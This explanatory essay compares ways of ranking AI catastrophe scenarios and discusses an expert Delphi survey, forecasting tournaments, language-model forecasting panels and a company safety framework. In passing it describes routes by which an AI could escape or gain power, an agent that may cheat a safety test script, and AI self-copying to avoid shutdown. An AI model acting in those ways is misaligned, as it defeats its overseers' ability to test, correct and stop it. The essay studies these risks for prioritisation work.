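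The AI might not need to escape, for instance. Its owners could release it because they want to make money, think it is safe, believe it deserves freedom, or are dying and desperate for a cure. It could also stay confined while a company follows its advice, which has never been wrong and which no employee dares to ignore. It would not have to be superintelligent either, since skill at one crucial thing, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, might be enough. And an AI that expects a rival system to overtake it might act early, despite poor odds of success, and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains it.

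*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the two kinds of model their names. In a conjunctive model like Carlsmith's, several conditions must hold together, so the total can't exceed the probability of any one of them. In a disjunctive model any condition is enough, so the total can't be lower than the most probable one:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one route) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of escaping, a 5% chance of gaining power because its owners release it for profit, and a 2% chance of gaining power as an adviser nobody dares overrule. The chance that at least one of these happens is between 5% and 10%, and it is 9.7% if the routes are independent. Adding the three probabilities counts any overlap between routes twice. Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI could gain a good deal of power gradually and then find a way to make itself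 far more powerful, a scenario that belongs to two routes.

Splitting one entry in a ranked list into five therefore lowers the rank of all five, although the danger hasn't changed. So it is better to rank groups of scenarios that the same safeguard would prevent. A backup system for hospital alarms, for example, should get credit for the deaths it prevents in both B and C.

Adding routes can also make the total too high. People seldom assign 0.01% to a far-fetched route when 1% already seems cautious. Twenty independent routes at 1% each give an 18% chance that at least one happens, so listing enough far-fetched routes can produce an alarming total.

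### Scores from 1 to 5

Many organisations avoid these calculations by scoring risks or asking people to rank them, as a 2026 survey of 272 experts did. A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* likewise rates each scenario separately for likelihood and severity, with a severity of 10 meaning certain existential catastrophe.

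Suppose an analyst scores each of the three scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means under 1% a year, 3 means 5% to 25%, and 4 means 25% to 75%. A severity of 3 means 100 to 999 deaths, and 5 means 100,000 or more.

| Scenario | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 × 3 | 12 | 200 |
| C | 3 × 3 | 9 | 20 |
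| A | 1 × 5 | 5 | 5,000 |

The most harmful scenario is now last. The scores are ordinal, so they show which scenario ranks higher but not by how much, and multiplying them treats the gaps between scores as real quantities. A's severity score is only 5/3 of B's, though A would kill 2,000 times as many people. The likelihood scale shrinks B's advantage by much less, since B is 80 times as likely as A and scores 4 times as high. If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the scores would be logarithms, and the analyst should add them instead of multiplying.

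Failure mode and effects analysis often ends with a similar calculation. Engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A might get 10 × 1 × 6 = 60, B 6 × 8 × 2 = 96, and C 5 × 5 × 9 = 225. C comes first because the missing logs make it hard to detect, which is useful information that a two-dimensional matrix would leave out. But doubling the detection score raises the result as much as doubling the severity score, even when doubling severity means a million deaths instead of a few hundred. The result also looks more precise than it is, because it ranges from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values.

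In the best-known criticism of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, as the scale above does with 100,000 deaths and human extinction, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

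Lists of AI risks probably have this pattern, since they include everyday fraud as well as pandemics and extinction. Cox also found that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risks, because each has to choose which of many possible outcomes to score. Nor do the categories show how to divide a budget. Cox advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. A matrix may still help start a discussion, but multiplying its scores is not a sound way to decide which risks to drop.

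### Bands of likelihood and severity

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes a compromise between scores and exact probabilities. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can often estimate failure rates from a component's track record, but a new AI model has no such record and can't easily be broken into components. Under the framework, assessors therefore choose one band for likelihood and one for severity, each spanning, for example, an order of magnitude.

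Assessors first review the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its access to the world, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then trace a path from the system to the harm and choose the two bands, using tables with concrete reference points so that different assessors mean the same thing by "severe". They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

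Applied to the three invented scenarios, bands that each span a factor of ten would give:

| Scenario | Likelihood band | Severity band (deaths) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% to 1% | 1 million to 10 million | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| B | 10% to 100% | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| C | 10% to 100% | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 1,000 |

A comes first again, because its lowest value equals B's highest. The bands leave B and C tied, although B's expected harm is ten times larger. The tie is acceptable when the inputs are this uncertain, because it is less misleading than a wrong order would be.

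The framework deliberately favours breadth over precision, on the view that a rough answer to the right question is better than a precise answer to a narrower one. Its categories overlap on purpose so that assessors miss less. The report card's total is probably the framework's weak point, because it may count one danger several times unless assessors merge duplicates. For paths that share steps, the framework suggests Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others.

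### Where money and effort change the outcome

Expected harm measures how bad a problem is, and someone with money to spend also needs to know how much of it the money would remove. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often split this into three factors:

deaths averted per extra dollar = expected deaths × share of risk removed per 1% more spending × percentage increase in spending per extra dollar

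They call these importance, tractability and neglectedness. A small problem can win if almost nobody is working on it:

| Scenario | Expected deaths | Current spending | Extra spending | Risk removed | Deaths averted per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | $500 million | $1 million | 0.1% | 5 |
| B | 200 | $20 million | $1 million | 5% | 10 |
| C | 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% | 100 |

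A is 250 times as important as C, but C is 5,000 times as neglected, so the order is the reverse of the ranking by expected harm. The rate for C holds only for the first $100,000, which would pay for staff to write the test scripts. After that, the money should go to B. Neglect by itself is an unreliable sign, because people may have abandoned a problem after finding that nothing works.

In the slides *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests a simpler test, which sorts possible futures by whether people's efforts matter. In a bumper scenario things turn out well whatever people do, in a waterfall scenario disaster happens whatever they do, and in a tightrope scenario the outcome depends on what they do. Other things being equal, people who work on reducing catastrophic risk should mostly act as if they are in a tightrope scenario,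 because their work can't change the outcome in the other two.

Garfinkel separates the three by how much protection turns out to be necessary. If mild rules are enough, the world has bumpers, and if only impossibly strict rules are enough, it faces a waterfall. Between these, the chance of catastrophe rises as AI systems become more dangerous and falls as people learn to test them, defend against them and restrict them. Partial measures help by lowering the peak risk or shortening the dangerous period, so a moderately reliable safety test is worth having even if it could never remove the risk by itself.

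Suppose 4,900 of A's 5,000 expected deaths come from cases in which the terrorists already have a copy of a model, no company can recall it, and nothing else would stop them in time. Effort could then prevent 100 of A's expected deaths, perhaps 150 of B's and all 20 of C's, so the order becomes B, A, C.

Acting as if safety work can prevent a disaster is different from believing that it probably can. A company deciding whether to build a dangerous model has to give full weight to the disasters that safety work can't prevent, because they are a reason not to build it. Whether a disaster is preventable also depends on who is trying to prevent it. A government that can stop the project may easily prevent a disaster that a safety researcher can't.

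### Planning for the worst case

A different approach is to ignore probabilities and prepare for the worst outcome. *AI Neorealism* lists several ways in which AI could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, including misuse, power-seeking systems, and AI systems gradually acquiring nearly everything through innocent-looking transactions. It then proposes that designers stop trying to list every way and instead make a "quasi-worst-case assumption" that training may, through bad luck, produce a capable system that behaves badly in unfamiliar situations. Designers can't count on larger neural networks behaving as well as current ones, but they may still assume that some facts about the world can be kept from the system. The proposed remedies are guarantees that hold whatever the system's goals are, such as a very high probability that it shuts down within a set time.

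In scenario C, someone who plans this way removes the agent's access to the script, so they don't need to find out whether it made a mistake or cheated. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine such absolute requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. The researchers want the same for AI but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about systems whose workings they don't understand.

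The ranking this rule gives depends on how bad a case the analyst is willing to imagine. The worst credible version of A might kill 100 million people. For C, it might be a secretly hostile successor that runs hospitals, power stations and waterworks across a country and causes a million deaths. For B, it might be 5,000 deaths. The order is then A, C, B. But anyone can move a scenario up by adding another disaster to it, and all scenarios that end in extinction tie for first place.

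The exercise also shows that the original table was wrong to give each scenario a single death toll. If the million-death version of C has even a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, it adds 100 expected deaths a year, five times C's original total. Expected harm should include such rare outcomes, and analysts who score only the typical case leave them out.

### Ordering by embarrassment

*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* ranks disasters by how foolish people would look for failing to prevent them. The post argues that forecasts like Carlsmith's may miss some dangers because forecasters who reason about everyone's incentives tend to assume that somebody will deal with the easy problems. It gives three reasons to doubt this assumption: easy problems don't always get solved on the first try, someone can miss an idea that is obvious to nearly everyone else, and one person's mistake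 is sometimes enough to cause a disaster. For example, if 30 companies could each cause the same disaster, and each has a 3% chance of overlooking the obvious precaution, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 60%.

Terrorists who misuse a model come first on the post's list, because AI companies already know about this danger and work on it. Next are chatbots that imitate angry or villainous people and end up doing what such people would do. Further down are systems that people put in charge because their work looks good, although nobody can check its long-term effects. The list isn't a recommended order for solving the problems, and the post describes the measure as subjective.

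For an AI company, C is arguably the most embarrassing of the three invented scenarios, since an engineer could have found the flaw by deleting one log. A would be next, especially if the terrorists used a known trick to get past the model's refusals. B might come last because the criminals could have used many other tools. A hospital with no backup would probably put B first.

### Strategies that hold up across several futures

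Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, starts from the poor record of forecasts about AI. In a long tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and specialists argued for months and still didn't converge. The organisation recommends scenario planning, in which analysts describe several plausible futures and look for a strategy that works in most of them. ("Scenario" here means a state of the world, and not a sequence of steps that leads to harm.)

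Analysts construct the futures by combining uncertain features of the world. Three possible arrival dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty for making it safe give nine futures, which analysts can go through one by one. Combinations matter because one feature can reverse people's preferences about another. Most people would rather have 20 years to prepare than 5, but if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, they might want its benefits sooner.

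However, the grid soon becomes unmanageable. A study of European competition law had five features and 486 combinations, so the researchers mostly examined one feature at a time, which left out how the features combine. Another study had 14 features and 15,116,544 possible futures. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four, but this reintroduces the expert forecasts that scenario planning was meant to avoid.

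Convergence Analysis also asks whether a strategy lasts. Even a policy that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year leaves a risk of about 63% over a century, so the yearly risk has to keep falling.

The three invented scenarios can be compared across three possible futures. In the first, the leading companies' models stay far ahead of freely available ones. In the second, free models catch up. In the third, AI agents write nearly all safety tests. Hospital backups are useful in all three futures, while staff-written tests matter most in the third. Stricter refusals in commercial models, the main safeguard against A in this example, do little once terrorists can download an equally good model. The order of investment is therefore B, C, A.

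### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Order | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A, B, C | Which dangers deserve a thorough study |
| Matrix scores | B, C, A | Starting a discussion |
| Risk priority number | C, B, A | Finding hidden faults within one system |
| Likelihood and severity bands | A, then B and C tied | Comparing risks when data are poor |
| Deaths averted per dollar | C, B, A | Where the next grant should go |
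| Tightropes | B, A, C | What a researcher should work on |
| Worst case | A, C, B | Which events need an absolute safeguard |
| Embarrassment | C, A, B | What to check just before a release |
| Several futures | B, C, A | Laws and equipment that have to last |

Each scenario comes first under at least two rules, so an organisation that picks its rule after seeing the order can justify almost any choice of top scenario. It should choose and publish its rule before it ranks the scenarios.

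It can also use different rules for different decisions, or several conditions instead of a single score, as OpenAI does with its five criteria for the capabilities it tracks. An AI company facing these three scenarios might spend its first $100,000 on having staff write the test scripts, and the next few million on helping hospitals buy backups. It might also refuse to release any model that gives terrorists substantial help with a pathogen, however well A's safeguards score per dollar. The first two are spending decisions, so funding one project leaves less money for another. The third limits what the company may do, and it can apply however the company divides its budget.

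## What an expert survey of AI risks measures

Most rules for ranking scenarios need a probability and a size of harm for each one. Most AI risks have no records from which to estimate these, so researchers ask experts. In June 2026, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT repository. The results are easy to misread because they depend heavily on how the team defined a catastrophe and on who rated which risk.

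### How the experts gave their ratings

The team used the Delphi method, which the US research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Panellists answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most senior person. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

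To qualify, a person needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies. Experts rated only the fields they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the team asked how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years, and experts spread 100 points across the levels. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here:

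| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
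| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the survey.

The experts did this twice for each risk. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts. The team kept this description short because experts would have struggled to interpret a specific figure, such as a share of national income. As a result, experts may have imagined quite different policies.

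The team then averaged the points for each risk and calculated its mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

### Near ties at the top

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

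| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Three risks tie for first place, and the fifth is only 0.05 behind them. It would have tied too if its raters had moved an average of 5 of their 100 points up by one level. The confidence intervals show how much each average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for errors that the experts share. All five intervals overlap, and the value 17.5% lies inside every one.

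The survey gives better evidence for a leading group of risks than for a single top risk, and even the group depends on the measure. Experts gave AI misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe, but it isn't in the top five. False information is in the top five with a 12.8% chance, because experts put more of its points on the middle severity levels.

Like other averages of ordinal scores, mean severity can also rank a less harmful risk above a more harmful one. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4.0, while one with even odds of catastrophic or minor harm scores 3.5. But the first could mean 100 deaths, while the second could mean a 50% chance of more than a million, or over 500,000 expected deaths. The levels are also so wide that, judged by deaths alone, the flawed successor test (200 deaths), the attack on hospital networks (500) and the terrorists' pathogen (1,000,000)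 would all count as severe.

### What mitigation changes

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Three of these were at 12% (dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralization; inequality and unemployment). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

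The order changed as well. Environmental harm and inequality joined the leaders, and competitive dynamics fell well behind them:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

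The team offers three explanations for the large falls. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, people may already be reducing them, or the risks may have started with higher probabilities and so had more room to fall. The last explanation fits four of the five risks in the table, because their probabilities fell by similar proportions. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by a larger proportion, perhaps because of the scenario's wording. A race to release unsafe AI is largely a failure by companies and governments to take precautions, and the scenario assumes that they take some. The 7% is therefore poor evidence that a race would be easy to stop.

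Some experts explained why other risks would persist. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes power centralization hard to reverse by technical means. Another expected data centres to keep using large amounts of energy whatever anyone did. But fewer experts rated environmental harm than any other risk, so its place among the top-ranked risks is less certain.

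The team didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so we can't learn this from the two scenarios. In effective altruists' terms, the survey covers importance but not tractability or neglectedness.

### Severity, concern and responsibility

The team also asked every expert to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

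Competitive dynamics, which tied for first place by severity, is not in this top five. The difference is larger for overreliance on AI, which is 8th by concern and 20th by severity. One possible reason is that everyone could vote on every risk, while only people who claimed expertise rated its severity. The two questions also measure different things, because someone may worry about people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots without expecting a million deaths, and the severity scale doesn't cover loneliness or lost skills. A ranking by concern can include harms that the scale leaves out, but it doesn't estimate their size.

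Experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged information, finance and national security the most exposed of 14 sectors of the economy. They agreed more on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. Where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings for groups such as users and developers met the team's test for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

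### What counts as a catastrophe

The top level of the scale combines outcomes that few people would consider equal. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to a $100 billion loss values each death at $100,000. The team acknowledges that permanent authoritarian rule, also at the top level, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The team raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in a trial version because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss counts as neither severe nor catastrophic.

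As a result, the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks might mostly reflect mass deaths or mostly reflect expensive computer crime. These call for different safeguards, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one it reflects.

The experts also had no agreed baseline. In the survey's supplement, one of them describes a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, making them less likely to get transplants and more likely to die. The alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. The expert asks whether to count all the deaths that follow from using the formula, or only those beyond what would have happened without it. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the survey, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If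 they hardly changed, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that existed anyway. A later survey could test this by asking for both probabilities.

Readers also can't combine the percentages into one chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. The pathogen scenario, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies could help cause it. The team didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe is, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against calculating it from the separate figures. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But if the same few events caused the catastrophes in every category, the survey's estimates would be consistent with a chance as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

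The percentages can, however, be added to give the expected number of categories that reach catastrophe, because that sum doesn't require the risks to be independent. The top five contribute 0.9, and the other 13 risks at 10% or more contribute at least 1.3. The experts' averages therefore imply that, under business as usual, the expected number by September 2030 is at least two of the 24 categories, though a single event could count in more than one category. If no category reaches catastrophe by then, that will be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but not much, because when risks are correlated, often none of them happens.

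### Who rated which risk

Each risk had its own set of raters, so a difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect differences between the raters. People often specialise in a danger because it worries them, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Either effect may be stronger in some fields than in others.

An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and a tenth gives it 90%, their mean is 10.8%. The team found that experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe, and that disagreement was greater for risks without historical precedents, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

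All this makes it hard to defend the paper's claim that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. The paper cites guidelines for US dams, which engineers apply to estimates for a particular dam. But it says the survey's percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Small changes to the scale could also move a risk across the 10% line. The percentages are a good reason to investigate these risks further, but they don't show that AI has failed a safety standard.

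### Why forecasting tournaments give such different numbers

In a forecasting tournament, people compete to give accurate probabilities. The most elaborate one on existential risk took place in 2022, with both AI experts and superforecasters. The same organisers followed it in 2023 with a smaller project for people who disagreed strongly about AI. Their estimates look nothing like those in the Delphi survey:

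| Exercise | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
| 2023 project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% (medians) |

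Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. The tournament's definition of catastrophe requires 800 times as many deaths and excludes financial losses. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few high answers can raise, while the tournaments report medians. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median was 3%, so the mean must have been at least 3.8% and may have been much higher.

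The Delphi team considers its figures broadly consistent with forecasting websites, to within a factor of ten. But the forecast it cites concerns 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, so this comparison is also loose.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters' on the same question. The Delphi team knew that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but chose specialists anyway because distinguishing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that generalists lack. That reasoning is sound for ranking the risks, but the absolute percentages are probably higher than superforecasters would give.

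The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and talking, the typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

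Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about technical progress explain part of it. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon AI will become far more capable than people in every relevant field. They also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI will do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years.

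The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

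The institute also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on its summary suggested that the group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that if such an argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. A third pointed out that, in the concerned group's own summary, survival required many things to go right. The two groups therefore disagree about whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that depends on many things all happening. A model like Carlsmith's can't settle this disagreement, because it multiplies the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe and so assumes that catastrophe depends on all of them.

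### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk of asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI development or of how governments will respond. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile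 estimate among superforecasters.

A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet to be 95% sure of detecting the difference from their scores, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters mostly overestimate AI risk, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or forecast it.

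Their argument is partly about legitimacy. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the free release of AI models, must give an explanation that reasonable people can accept, and that a numerical guess doesn't qualify. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, so their argument doesn't apply to a safety team that ranks its own catalogue, although the team faces the same uncertainty.

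The argument against using a single probability of extinction to justify a costly law is strong. It applies less to parts of the Delphi survey, which looks only five years ahead and includes risks with a history, such as fraud and cyberattacks. It applies most to dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which rank near the top of the survey, because experts have little history to draw on for them.

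One reply to the broader argument is that governments have to set priorities anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. A minister who ignores a risk because nobody can measure it has in effect treated it as small, and a stated number at least lets others see and dispute that judgement. The cruxes partly answer the claim that little evidence could change anyone's mind, because the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change theirs. Some decisions also don't need an exact figure. For example, backup alarms in hospitals may be worth buying whether the chance of a large cyberattack is 2% or 20%.

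None of these replies makes the numbers accurate. A government could reasonably use the numbers to decide which risks to investigate and which policies to test against a wide range of probabilities. It should be reluctant to adopt any policy that would be justified if the probability of the risk were 10% but not if it were 1%.

### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and experts can't easily reconvene when the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether language models could take the experts' place. Five copies of a model receive the same briefing but different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, a mediator (also a language model) summarises the answers, and the panellists revise their estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus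 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

Nobody can look up the true answer to most risk questions. But any reliable estimator should be accurate on similar questions with known answers and should respond to relevant evidence, so Lorenz and Fritz checked for both.

For the first check, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the results of other agents. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' rates. For the second, they hid the names of the agents and the tests. On two of the three sets of tasks, the correlation between estimates and true rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The models were clearly using the information they were given, but most of the improvement over guessing the average came from the agents' names.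 The models may do much worse on a danger that resembles nothing in their training data.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates* (2025), Murray and colleagues asked two panels of human experts how likely attackers would be to succeed in writing malware with help from AI models of different abilities. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of one human panel, which is also encouraging, but the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. How closely GPT-5.1's panel matches human experts therefore depends a good deal on which experts it is compared with.

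The model panels did worse at estimating how many criminals would launch ransomware attacks and how often. An estimate of total harm multiplies these counts by the chance of success and the damage per attack, so if the number of attackers is three times too high, the expected harm is too. The panels also diverged from human experts on forecasts of the distant future. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.1's answers for the year 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

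Model panels are easy to rerun, which makes unclear questions easier to find and fix. One briefing stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The MIT team can't as easily give its experts a clear baseline for the kidney patients and ask them again.

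Agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence that they are right. The panellists' estimated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In the ransomware study, discussion reduced the average difference between roles from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between the two underlying models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between different models, rather than by how closely a panel agrees at the end.

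## Designing a safety framework from scenarios

Most leading AI companies have a safety framework, a document that sets out how dangerous a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a known pathogen. To get from a scenario to a decision about a particular model, a company has to choose the scenario, find the capability it depends on, set a threshold for that capability, attach safeguards to it, design a test and judge the risk that remains.

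### Six decisions about one pathogen

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a danger close to scenario A, in which terrorists use an AI model to make a pathogen.

OpenAI splits the biological danger into two scenarios. In one, a "novice" with a basic technical background makes a known pathogen. In the other, an expert makes a new one, or the model does all the work itself. The scenarios require different abilities from the model, so each has its own threshold.

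**Capability.** An AI model doesn't much affect whether terrorists can get money and a laboratory or avoid the police, so the relevant capability is whatever helps with the step that AI changes most. Touzet and colleagues say that identifying this step is one reason to quantify each of them. Suppose novices succeed at the laboratory work 2% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it. If the other steps stay the same, the model makes the scenario 15 times as likely, so the company should test whether its model helps with laboratory work.

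A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide, in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and that help enables the novice to create it. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, each increase in help could look small while the total grew.

Nobody can ethically check whether novices succeed in making a pathogen, so OpenAI tests for indicators that should correlate with success. Its questions cover five stages, from the idea through acquiring and growing the material to releasing it. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. The tests use a version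 of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

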